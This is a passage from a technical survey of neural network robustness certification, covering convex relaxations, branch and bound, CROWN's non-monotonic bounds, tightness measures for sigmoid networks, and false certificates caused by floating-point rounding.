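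The triangle constrains the output $z$ only through the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead describe the smallest convex set that contains $z$ together with all the separate inputs to the neuron. In the example this adds two inequalities,

$$z \le x_1, \qquad z \le 1 - x_2.$$

The second gives $x_2 + z \le 1$, so the margin is at least 0.2, the exact value.

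A neuron with 100 inputs can need up to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ such inequalities, according to a formula from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. Their algorithm solves the triangle relaxation, checks each neuron for the inequality that the current solution violates most, adds those inequalities and solves again, so it never has to list them all. Finding the most violated inequality for a neuron takes time proportional to its number of inputs. The added inequalities, called cutting planes, hold for every true activation, so the relaxation stays sound.

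FastC2V, a faster version, keeps one lower and one upper line per neuron but may take the upper line from the new family. It certified more images than the full triangle relaxation on six of seven networks.

Other methods constrain several neurons at once. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1, 1]$, and let two neurons receive $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Each input can reach 2, but not at the same time as the other, and the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ never add up to more than 2. The triangle relaxations allow a sum of 3, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. A multi-neuron relaxation can add the constraint $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$.

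Such constraints help only because the two inputs depend on each other. Salman and colleagues prove that if the inputs of a ReLU layer could vary independently within their bounds, the separate triangles would already form the smallest convex set for the whole layer. Semidefinite relaxations capture some of this dependence through products of neuron values.

Multi-neuron constraints take a lot of computation to apply to a whole network, so recent work applies them selectively. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use a heuristic to choose a small set of neurons for these constraints and keep single-neuron bounds for the rest. When they added this method to the Marabou verifier, it solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks than the base version.

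### Why no fixed convex relaxation is always exact

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that no multi-neuron relaxation, however strong, can reach $m^*$ on every network unless its constraints can span the entire network. They start with the strongest possible layer-wise relaxation, which handles all the neurons of a layer jointly but never links non-adjacent layers.

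Their example has two inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and a first layer that computes

$$u_1 = \max(0, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, with each absolute value written as two ReLUs. The margin is this sum minus 0.5.

The pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that real inputs produce fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The sum of absolute values is at least 1 everywhere on this shape, so the true minimum margin is 0.5. A convex set that contains both spikes also contains $(1,1)$, the midpoint of their tips, where the margin is $-0.5$. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point because they do not involve the inputs, which would rule it out. The bound is therefore at most $-0.5$, so the network is not certified even though it is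 robust.

Mao and colleagues prove that for any input polytope and any chosen error, there is a network on which the strongest layer-wise relaxation is off by at least that much. Multiplying a network's output weights by a constant also multiplies the error.

Linking more layers does not remove the error in general. Suppose a relaxation can take the exact convex hull of any group of consecutive layers that covers at most 99% of the network's depth. We can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two halves of the example. The function stays the same, but with enough of these layers no group covers both halves, and the error returns. The same holds for any fixed fraction below 100%. At 100%, the relaxation is the convex hull of the true set $S$. This gives the exact minimum, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set and on its convex hull, but finding that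 hull is no easier than the original problem.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the name "single-neuron barrier" is misleading, because the barrier also applies to multi-neuron relaxations. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and formalise their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. These are worst-case constructions, so we can't infer from them how large the error is on a typical trained network.

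They also give two ways to make the layer-wise relaxation exact. One is to add neurons that leave the network's function unchanged. If the true minimum margin is $m^*$, we can replace the output $m$ with

$$m^* + \max(0, m - m^*).$$

The construction doesn't change the output on real inputs, because $m$ is never below $m^*$ there. But the relaxation now returns at least $m^*$, because a ReLU's output cannot be negative. The construction is not useful as an algorithm, since writing it down requires knowing $m^*$. It does show that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that the relaxation bounds exactly on a given region.

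Mao and colleagues claim that no single-neuron relaxation can do this. That seems too strong for one output and one fixed input region. The added ReLU only needs the constraint $z \ge 0$, which the triangle relaxation includes. In the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, adding this ReLU with $m^* = 0.2$ raises the triangle's lower bound from $-0.3$ to the exact value, 0.2. The separation may still hold under a stricter requirement, such as requiring the relaxation to bound a single network exactly on every box.

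The other way is to partition the inputs. If each part is a convex polytope and remains one after every layer, the strongest layer-wise relaxation is exact on each part, and the lowest of the results is the exact minimum. In the two-spike example, splitting the inputs by which first-layer neurons are active separates the spikes, so no part produces the false point $(1,1)$.

### How branch and bound reaches the exact value

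Branch and bound does this partitioning automatically. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, credit Bunel and colleagues with applying it successfully to neural networks. For a ReLU network, the procedure is:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, certify the input.
2. Otherwise, run the network on an input where the bound is low. If the real margin there is negative, the input is an adversarial example and the search can stop.
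3. If neither happens, pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into one part where $\hat z \ge 0$ and one where $\hat z \le 0$. In each part, that neuron is linear and needs no relaxation.
4. Bound each part, set aside those with a positive bound, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on the others. If no parts are left, certify the input.

In the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, one split is enough to certify the input that the triangle relaxation could not. The margin is $1.2 - x_1$ where $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $1.2 - x_2$ where $x_1 \le x_2$. Its minimum on each part is 0.2, which is positive, so the input is certified.

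Let $L_j$ be the lower bound on part $j$ and $m^*_j$ the true minimum there. A sound method gives $L_j \le m^*_j$, and the parts together cover the ball, so

$$\min_j L_j \ \le\ \min_j m^*_j \ =\ m^*.$$

The search's bound never exceeds the exact value, however long the search runs. It reaches that value once every unstable neuron has been split, because only linear programs are left. If the search stops early, the lowest bound over the current parts is still valid. With heuristic bounds, the search may not improve at every split, but it still ends at the exact value if it solves the final linear programs exactly.

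Fast methods such as CROWN had trouble with that last condition because they bound the margin over the whole ball and ignore the conditions that define a part. Wang and colleagues add these conditions with multipliers. On the part where $\hat z \ge 0$, the term $-\beta\hat z$ is never positive for $\beta \ge 0$. If we add this term to the margin, any lower bound on their sum is also a lower bound on the margin. For example, suppose we want a lower bound on $x$ over $[-1, 1]$ with the condition $x \ge 0$. Ignoring the condition gives $-1$. With the multiplier, we minimise $(1 - \beta)x$ over $[-1, 1]$, and $\beta = 1$ gives the correct value, 0.

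The multipliers also identify empty parts. In the four-input network, whose neurons receive $x$ and $x - \tfrac12$, the first neuron cannot be inactive while the second is active, because that would require $x \le 0$ and $x \ge \tfrac12$. On this impossible part the margin formula becomes $b + 2x - 1$. A method that ignores the conditions reports a minimum of $b - 3$ at $x = -1$, which is negative for all four inputs, and has no neurons left to split. Multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the two conditions turn the formula into

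$$b + 2x - 1 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2(\tfrac12 - x).$$

Setting $\beta_2 = \beta_1 + 2$ cancels $x$ and leaves $b + \tfrac12\beta_1$, which grows without limit as $\beta_1$ increases. No nonempty part can have an unlimited lower bound, so this part is empty and the search can discard it. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete, while plain CROWN in the same search needs a separate linear-programming check.

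A tighter relaxation cannot raise the certified accuracy that a complete search can ultimately reach, but it can reduce the number of parts the search has to examine. In larger networks with many unstable neurons, fixing one of them changes the bound very little, so a better bound on each part saves many splits. Ferrari and colleagues therefore put multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound, and they report gains in certified accuracy of up to 28% on difficult networks. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the search needs no more parts with the strongest layer-wise relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly on one family of networks.

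### Certified accuracy against attack accuracy

The table combines two sets of experiments on the same public networks to show how much each improvement gained. The triangle figures come from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, who also used the triangle relaxation to compute the intermediate bounds, so these figures show the single-neuron barrier itself. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues. The multi-neuron method is PRIMA, the strongest of its kind in their comparison. All figures are percentages of the same 1,000 test images, and the radius differs between networks.

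| Network | CROWN | Triangle | Joint inputs of one neuron | Several neurons | Branch and bound | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 16.0 | 20.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 neurons | 25.9 | 30.7 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 24.2 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
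| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |

Perfecting the single-neuron relaxation gained little. On the first network, moving from CROWN to the triangle added about 4 percentage points, while moving from the triangle to joint inputs added almost 23. Branch and bound certified the most images on every network. Among the MNIST networks, the large convolutional network had the smallest gap between CROWN and the attack. It was also the only one of the five networks trained to be easy to certify.

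The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set very small weights in the convolutional networks to zero before running the linear programs, because the solver had numerical problems. Wang and colleagues used an exact solver for some intermediate bounds of the fully connected networks. The column order is also not proved at every step. An older multi-neuron method, kPoly, certified more images than the joint-input method on two of these networks and fewer on the other three.

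These figures place the exact robust accuracy of the small convolutional MNIST network between 72.7% and 73.2%, so a better certifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most about 0.5 percentage points. For the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the range is 73.5% to 91.1%. That gap may include robust images that were not proved robust before the search timed out, and images with adversarial examples that the attack missed.

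Wang and colleagues also compared their branch-and-bound search with a semidefinite certifier, using 200 images per network and the published semidefinite results. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, CROWN certified 1.0% of the images, the semidefinite method 43.4% and branch and bound 70.5%, with an attack accuracy of 76.5%. The widest gap between branch and bound and attack accuracy was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the figures were 46.5% and 65.0%. On another CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certified more images than the semidefinite method, 41.5% against 40.0%. This can happen even with a perfect solver, because the basic semidefinite relaxation does not lie inside CROWN's, but Wang and colleagues also report that the semidefinite solver sometimes failed to converge.

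## When a tighter part gives a looser whole

The containment proof applies when the new relaxed set for the whole network lies inside the old one. Linear certifiers such as CROWN usually choose bounding lines one neuron at a time, using a rule based on the region around a single ReLU. With such rules, shrinking the input region, tightening an intermediate bound or reducing the area around a neuron can lower the final bound, even though every bound along the way is sound. When this happens, the new relaxed set does not lie inside the old one, so the proof doesn't apply.

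### A smaller input region with a looser bound

When the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU $z = \max(0, \hat z)$ ranges over $[-3, 2]$, CROWN uses the lower line $z \ge 0$ because 2 is less than 3. This gives a lower bound of 0 on the output, which is exact. If the interval shrinks to $[-1, 2]$, CROWN switches to the line $z \ge \hat z$ because 2 exceeds 1, and the lower bound falls to $-1$ even though the true minimum is still 0. If the margin is $0.5 + z$, CROWN certifies the larger region with a bound of 0.5 but fails to certify the smaller one, where its bound is $-0.5$.

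Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use these two intervals to prove that CROWN is not inclusion-isotonic. Let $F$ be a bounding method that assigns an interval of outputs to each box $B$ of inputs. It is inclusion-isotonic if

$$B' \subseteq B \ \Longrightarrow\ F(B') \subseteq F(B).$$

Interval arithmetic has this property. Any method that has it and is exact on single points is also sound, because each point $x$ in $B$ is itself a box inside $B$, so $f(x)$ lies in $F(B)$. But a method can be sound and exact on single points without having the property. CROWN is both, yet here its output interval grows from $[0, 2]$ to $[-1, 2]$ when the input interval shrinks.

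The cause is CROWN's rule for the slope, which minimises the relaxation's area. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reduces area minimisation to a condition at the midpoint of the interval. The area under a straight line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best lower line by area is the one that is highest there. For a ReLU, that means slope 1 if the midpoint is positive and slope 0 if it is negative. The interval $[-3, 2]$ has midpoint $-0.5$ and gets slope 0, while $[-1, 2]$ has midpoint $0.5$ and gets slope 1. With the upper limit fixed at 2, moving the lower limit from $-2.01$ to $-1.99$ switches the slope and drops the lower bound from 0 to $-1.99$. The same jump makes CROWN's loss discontinuous in training.

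This can happen even when the input region stays the same. Suppose a method that uses little compute bounds a hidden neuron's input by $[-3, 2]$ and a better method bounds it by $[-1, 2]$. With the better bounds, CROWN's bound on the margin $0.5 + z$ is lower by 1.

### Which relaxations stay nested

The triangle relaxation doesn't have this problem. Its two lower lines are the same on every interval. Its upper line is $0.4\hat z + 1.2$ on $[-3, 2]$ and $\tfrac23(\hat z + 1)$ on $[-1, 2]$. These upper lines meet at $\hat z = 2$, and at $\hat z = -1$ the upper bound falls from 0.8 to 0, so the new triangle lies inside the old one. The same is true whenever the interval shrinks, because the ReLU is convex and its chord over a smaller interval lies on or below its chord over a larger one. If the neuron becomes stable, its region shrinks to a piece of the ReLU's graph, which is also inside the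 old triangle.

The argument extends layer by layer to a whole network if the certifier also computes its intermediate bounds with the triangle relaxation. A smaller input region narrows the intermediate bounds, which shrinks the triangles and narrows the next layer's bounds, so the final bound cannot get looser.

In DeepZ, shrinking the input interval from $[-3, 2]$ to $[-1, 2]$ raises the lowest allowed output from $-1.2$ to about $-0.67$, so the output interval shrinks too. But the lower line gets steeper. At $\hat z = -1$ it drops from $-0.4$ to about $-0.67$, so the new shape is not inside the old one.

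| Relaxation | Output interval on $[-3, 2]$ | Output interval on $[-1, 2]$ | Lower limit at $\hat z = -1$, before and after | Is the new region inside the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ | 0, 0 | Yes |
| CROWN | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 2]$ | 0, −1 | No |
| DeepZ | $[-1.2, 2]$ | $[-0.67, 2]$ | −0.4, −0.67 | No |
| Triangle | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ | 0, 0 | Yes |

In a larger network, this can also loosen DeepZ's final bound. Suppose the margin is $0.1 + \max(0, x) - 0.4x$, whose true minimum is 0.1. On $[-3, 2]$, DeepZ's lower line for $\max(0, x)$ is $0.4x$, which cancels the last term and gives a bound of exactly 0.1. On $[-1, 2]$, the lower line is $\tfrac23 x$ and the bound falls to about $-0.17$, at $x = -1$, so DeepZ certifies the larger region but not the smaller one.

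A lower line with any fixed slope between 0 and 1 would keep the shapes nested. In CROWN and DeepZ, nesting can fail because the slope depends on the interval.

### Bounds that worsen but still converge

Boetius and colleagues use CROWN inside a search, so they needed to know how loose its bounds can get. Their algorithm bounds the probability that a network's output meets some condition when the input is random. It splits the input space into boxes, bounds the output on each box, and adds up the probability of the boxes where the bound shows whether the condition holds. To prove that the search finishes, they had to show that CROWN's bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, even if some splits make them looser.

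Boetius and colleagues did this with a second method, the CROWN Interval Extension. For a ReLU with input in $[l, u]$, it returns $[0, 0]$ if $u \le 0$ and $[l, u]$ otherwise. It treats linear layers with ordinary interval arithmetic. On the two example intervals it returns $[-3, 2]$ and $[-1, 2]$. These are nested, and each contains CROWN's interval. They prove that for any fully connected ReLU network, the extension is inclusion-isotonic and its interval contains CROWN's.

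The extension is looser even than IBP, so it is useful only in proofs, where it limits how loose CROWN can be. Passing through a ReLU never widens its interval. A linear layer multiplies the width by at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron. Let $L$ be the product of these sums over all layers. On a box of width $w$, the extension's interval is at most $Lw$ wide, and since CROWN's interval lies inside it,

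$$m^* - (\text{CROWN's lower bound}) \ \le\ L w.$$

CROWN therefore certifies any box with a true minimum margin $m^* > 0$ once the box is split into parts that are all narrower than $m^*/L$. This can take a very long time because $L$ can be large. With five layers and a largest sum of 10 in each, $L$ is 100,000.

### A smaller area and a worse bound

The earlier four-input example has the margin

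$$g = b - \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Both methods use the same upper line for the first neuron. The second neuron's input lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$, where CROWN's region has area 0.5 and DeepZ's has area 0.75. CROWN is therefore tighter by area, but its bound on the margin is $b - 1$, while DeepZ's is $b - 0.75$.

At $x = 1$, CROWN's lower line is at 0 and DeepZ's is at 0.125. At $x = -1$, CROWN's is still at 0 and DeepZ's is at $-0.375$, which accounts for DeepZ's extra area. The relaxed first neuron subtracts 1 from the margin at $x = 1$ and nothing at $x = -1$, so CROWN's bound falls from $b$ at $x = -1$ to $b - 1$ at $x = 1$, while DeepZ's is $b - 0.75$ everywhere. DeepZ is looser at $x = -1$, where CROWN's bound is above its minimum, and tighter at $x = 1$, where CROWN's bound reaches its minimum. DeepZ gives the better final bound despite its larger area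 because that bound depends only on the minimum, whereas area weights every value of $\hat z$ equally.

α-CROWN avoids the area rule by adjusting the slope to raise the final bound. In this example the best slope is 0.25, which gives the triangle's bound of $b - 0.75$. Suppose an optimiser starts at CROWN's choice, $\alpha = 0$, and moves in steps of 0.1. It gets bounds of $b - 1$, $b - 0.9$ and $b - 0.8$, so it certifies the input with $b = 0.9$ after two steps. The third step overshoots and the bound returns to $b - 0.9$, so the program should keep the best bound so far.

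The best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the first toy network, with margin $z_1 - 0.9z_2 + 2.1$, the lower bound is $0.3 + (\alpha - 0.9)x$ for $x$ in $[-1, 3]$, so the best slope is $\alpha = 0.9$.

| Margin | CROWN | DeepZ | Best slope | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b - \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ | $\alpha = 0$: $b - 1$ | $\alpha = 0.25$: $b - 0.75$ | $\alpha = 0.25$: $b - 0.75$ | $b - 0.5$ |
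| $z_1 - 0.9z_2 + 2.1$ | $\alpha = 1$: 0.2 | $\alpha = 0.75$: −0.15 | $\alpha = 0.9$: 0.3 | 0.3 |

A rule that uses only the interval $[l, u]$ cannot always choose the best slope, because two networks can have the same interval at a neuron but different best slopes.

### Neuron-wise and network-wise tightness

The choice of lines is wider for S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, where a certifier has to choose both an upper and a lower line. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways researchers have compared lines for a single neuron. One line may be closer to the function at every point, leave a smaller area between itself and the function, or give a narrower output range. The first measure cannot rank lines that cross, and the other two can rank the same lines differently.

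*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* separates tightness at a neuron from tightness of the whole network. Its neuron-wise tightest lines keep the neuron's output range exact: the upper line meets the function at the upper end of the interval and the lower line meets it at the lower end. Among the lines that do so, they leave the smallest area. Network-wise tightness concerns the linear bounds $f_{L,s}$ and $f_{U,s}$ that result for each class score $s$. A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if, compared with the bounds $\hat f_{L,s}$ and $\hat f_{U,s}$ from any other choice,

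$$\min_{x \in B} f_{L,s}(x) \ge \min_{x \in B} \hat f_{L,s}(x), \qquad \max_{x \in B} f_{U,s}(x) \le \max_{x \in B} \hat f_{U,s}(x)$$

for every $s$. Such a choice certifies whatever any other choice certifies when the certifier compares the ranges of the scores. Finding it is a convex problem for one hidden layer and a non-convex one for more.

A small example from the same work has two sigmoid neurons, each with an input in $[-2, 2]$. The smallest-area lines for each neuron are parallel and 0.055 apart. They bound the margin between $-0.079$ and 6.073, which doesn't certify the network because the lower bound is negative. Tangents at the two ends of the interval are about 0.34 apart and enclose roughly six times the area, but they bound the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which does certify it. The tangents are exact at the ends, while the smallest-area upper line reaches 0.935 at 2, where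 the sigmoid is 0.881. A gradient search over all the lines found a mixture of the two kinds that raised the lower bound to 0.307.

The same reversal appears on trained networks. In tests on 20 sigmoid networks with 100 images each, VeriNet, which minimises area, had the larger average certified radius on 13 networks, and another tool, DeepCert, had it on the other seven. The differences were at most about 3%. Xiao and colleagues found a larger difference on convolutional MNIST networks with six layers, where DeepCert certified an average radius of 0.0360 and VeriNet certified 0.0302. VeriNet was slightly ahead on the networks with four or five layers.

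The 20-network comparison examines where such differences come from by tracking the intermediate bounds in two networks with five hidden layers. From layer to layer, VeriNet's intervals became narrower than DeepCert's on one network and wider on the other. On both networks, the tool with the narrower intervals in the later layers certified the larger radius.

Choosing lines neuron by neuron is enough for one class of networks, in which all the weights leaving any given input have the same sign and all later weights are non-negative. Changing one input then moves every neuron in the same direction, so all the neurons reach their highest values at the same corner of the input box. Neuron-wise tightest lines are exact there, so they give the exact range of each class score and are network-wise tightest. IBP would also find these ranges exactly, since a single input produces all the highest values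 at once. The theorem covers only the separate scores, not the margin, which is harder because it subtracts one score from another and so introduces a negative weight.

NeWise, a tool that uses these lines, had the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks tested with non-negative weights, beating the other tools by about 2% to 96%. The higher figure of 251% in the paper's abstract compares the standard deviation of the radii across images, not their average. These networks are also unusual in that the ones trained on CIFAR-10 classified only about 40% of the test images correctly.

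Among networks with weights of both signs, NeWise beat VeriNet and DeepCert on all 11 convolutional networks but lost to both on all nine fully connected ones, by 5% to 12%. Xiao and colleagues later reported radii up to 64% larger than NeWise's on convolutional networks, using a different rule. For one of the two lines, their rule first tries the tangent at the neuron's value on the unperturbed image.

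Wu and colleagues point out a further problem with neuron-wise rules: the intermediate bounds are usually wider than the range of inputs a neuron can really receive, and the best line for the wide interval may not be the best one for the real range. In their small example, a score really lies between 0.127 and 0.392, but the computed range is 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider. Their tool estimates each neuron's real range from values the neuron actually reaches, found by sampling inputs or by gradient descent, and uses the estimate to choose the line. The line must still be valid on the whole wide interval, so a poor estimate can make the bound looser but cannot make it unsound. On a benchmark of 84 networks, Wu and colleagues report improvements of up to 71% over earlier tools.

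### How often bounds worsen in branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem to get better bounds, so a split that lowers the bound wastes time. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens in αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines optimised slopes with multipliers for the split conditions. They recorded the search trees for 500 problems on two MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, and compared the bound at each node with the bound at its parent.

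| Network | Tree size | Paths on which the bound never fell | Splits after which the bound did not fall | Falls made up by the next split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 163 | 98.1% | 99.8% | 69.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 2,535 | 72.3% | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 896 | 97.4% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 366 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 877 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

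On the four-layer MNIST network, more than a quarter of the paths contained a fall, although only 3.4% of the splits caused one. A fall near the root is counted in every path that passes through it, so the share of splits is a better measure of how often falls occur. On the CIFAR-10 networks, at least 95% of the falls disappeared at the next split.

Ren and colleagues attribute the falls in the bound to the search for slopes. After a split, the optimiser may find different slopes, so the new relaxed region need not lie inside the old one. With Planet, an older verifier based on the triangle relaxation, every split gives a subset of the previous region, so the bound cannot fall.

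With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same minimum as the triangle relaxation, and this minimum never falls after a split. If αβ-CROWN's bound falls after a split, the optimiser stopped before finding the best values or some intermediate bounds got looser.

None of this affects soundness, because the bound at each node is valid on its own. Ren and colleagues use the rarity of falls to speed up the search. Their method makes several splits at once and checks only some of the nodes along a path, treating the bounds as if they were sorted. The faster of its two versions cut the average running time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. A fall can send this method to the wrong place in the tree and waste time, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

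### Keeping what has already been proved

The simplest repair is to remember the old bound. Let $L(B)$ be a sound lower bound on the margin over a region $B$, and let $B'$ be a smaller region inside it. The true minimum over $B'$ is at least as high as the true minimum over $B$, so

$$L(B) \ \le\ m^*(B) \ \le\ m^*(B').$$

The old bound also holds on the smaller region, so the larger of $L(B)$ and $L(B')$ is a valid lower bound there. In the example with one ReLU, taking the larger value keeps the lower bound at 0 when CROWN returns $-1$. A program can do the same for intermediate bounds by keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each neuron.

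In branch and bound, keeping the parent's bound prevents the overall bound from falling, but it can't certify a subproblem by itself, because the search splits a parent only when its bound is not positive. Tighter intermediate bounds can help certify a subproblem, but they can also make CROWN switch slopes, which can loosen the final bound. A program should therefore keep both the old final bound and the old slopes.

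Keeping the old slopes is enough to stop the bound from falling when the input region shrinks, because the new shapes then lie inside the old ones. An optimiser that starts from the old slopes and keeps its best result will therefore at least match the old bound. After a ReLU split, the optimiser also needs suitable multipliers, because a method that ignores the split condition may use the line $z = \hat z$ where $\hat z$ is negative. The triangle relaxation gives nested regions without tracking slopes or multipliers, but it needs a linear-programming solver.

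The same reasoning settles what a certificate means when the method fails at a smaller radius. Let the input be a single number with $x_0 = 0$, and let the margin be

$$m = 0.5 + \max\big(0,\ 0.1 + x - \max(0, -x - 1)\big).$$

The margin is never below 0.5, so the network is robust at every radius. For radii up to 2, an always-active neuron with input $x + 2$ can supply the term $x$, so only the two maxima need relaxing.

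| Radius $\varepsilon$ | CROWN's interval for the outer neuron's input | Lower slope | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $[-0.4, 0.6]$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $[-0.9, 1.1]$ | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | $[-1.9, 1.6]$ | 0 | 0.5 |

CROWN certifies every radius below 0.6, fails from 0.6 to 1.2, and succeeds again from 1.2 to 2. Above a radius of 1, the inner maximum becomes unstable, which lowers the outer neuron's lower bound. Once that bound is further from zero than the upper bound, CROWN switches to slope 0, which is exact here.

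The certificate at 1.5 proves that no input within 1.5 of $x_0$ changes the prediction. Every input within 1 of $x_0$ is also within 1.5, so the network is robust at radius 1 as well. The failed run at radius 1 means only that CROWN could not prove this from the smaller ball alone. A binary search between 0 and 2 would test 1 first, fail, and end near 0.6, less than a third of the radius that CROWN can certify. Testing a few larger radii after a failure guards against this, and the largest radius that succeeds is certified even if smaller ones failed.

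## False certificates from rounding errors and faulty code

The proof that a sound relaxation never certifies a non-robust input assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. Real certifiers round after almost every operation, and some contain bugs. A rounding error or a bug can turn a negative bound into a positive one.

### Three meanings of soundness

Computers usually store a network's values in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 decimal digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. The effect is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three. Suppose the margin at some input is the sum

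$$100 + 0.6 - 100 - 0.8,$$

whose exact value is $-0.2$. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 100.6 to 101 and ends with $+0.2$. If it subtracts 100 from 100 first, nothing needs rounding and it gets $-0.2$. A certifier that used the first order would report a positive margin for a misclassified input.

Outward rounding prevents this error. The certifier carries an interval through the calculation, rounding its lower limit down and its upper limit up at every step. Working from left to right, it gets $[100, 101]$, then $[0, 1]$, then $[-0.8, 0.2]$. The final interval contains the exact value, and its lower limit is negative, so the certifier issues no certificate.

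But the network that people actually use is a floating-point program too. Take a second margin,

$$100 + 0.4 - 100 - 0.2,$$

whose exact value is $+0.2$. A certifier that cancels the hundreds first never has to round and gets the interval $[0.2, 0.2]$. If the deployed network adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 and returns $-0.2$. The certificate is true of the exact network and false of the deployed one.

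| Kind of soundness | What the guarantee covers | What can still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Over real numbers | The method on paper | The certifier's program rounds |
| Of the certifier's own arithmetic | The exact network, bounded by a program that rounds | The deployed network rounds too |
| For the deployed network | The outputs a particular computer can return | Someone changes the hardware, software or settings |

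Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the second kind theoretical soundness and the third practical soundness. They argue that certifiers have aimed for theoretical soundness when users need practical soundness.

### Why outward rounding does not cover the deployed network

Szász and colleagues prove their claim for plain sums of constants, and it extends to networks because every network computes sums. For any order of additions, outward rounding gives an interval that contains the exact sum. If the deployed network always adds in one known order, and the certifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule, the interval also contains the deployed output. In the second example, adding from left to right with outward rounding gives $[-0.2, 0.8]$, which includes the $-0.2$ that the network returns. But if the computer may add in any order, then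 for some inputs a certifier's interval misses a possible output.

The order often varies. It can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next.

A certifier could get a lower bound valid for every order of addition by finding the order that gives the lowest result and rounding outward while adding in that order. Szász and colleagues show that two obvious candidates, adding the numbers by decreasing value or by decreasing absolute value, don't always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard, like a closely related ordering problem.

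Better relaxations don't help, because CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum. DeepZ gives slightly wider intervals, but these can also miss outputs. Exact arithmetic inside the certifier doesn't help either. In the second example it would give 0.2, which is correct for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic but not for the one that runs in floating point.

These proofs establish that failures exist, and say nothing about how common they are.

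### Tests on altered networks

Szász and colleagues tested whether real tools fail in this way by altering a robustly trained MNIST network so that its behaviour depended on the numerical environment. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% when given one image at a time.

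They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 images, where the right response was to certify none.

| Altered network | Configurations that certified no image |
|---|---|
| Depends on precision | 0 of 10 |
| Depends on order, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| Depends on order, middle case | 4 of 10 |
| Depends on order, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

In the hardest case, the altered behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments tested. Those certificates were wrong only for orders of addition that a computer could use but none of these environments did.

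Two earlier studies exploited narrower weaknesses. According to Szász and colleagues, the method of Jia and Rinard (2021) works only when the certifier and the deployed network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some verifiers call. When Szász and colleagues tried a network from that study, three of the eight configurations that could process it gave false certificates, which the researchers attribute to the use of optimisation.

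All these experiments used networks designed to cause the failure. The results matter most to users who certify networks from untrusted sources, and they don't measure the error rate for ordinary networks.

### Whether tighter bounds are more exposed to rounding

A loose bound sits well below the true minimum margin, and this slack can absorb rounding errors. Let the slack be $s = m^* - m_R$, where $m_R$ is the relaxed minimum. Suppose the certifier's reported bound differs from $m_R$ by less than $\eta$, and the deployed network's margin falls below the exact one by at most $\delta$. If the reported bound is positive, then $m_R > -\eta$, and therefore

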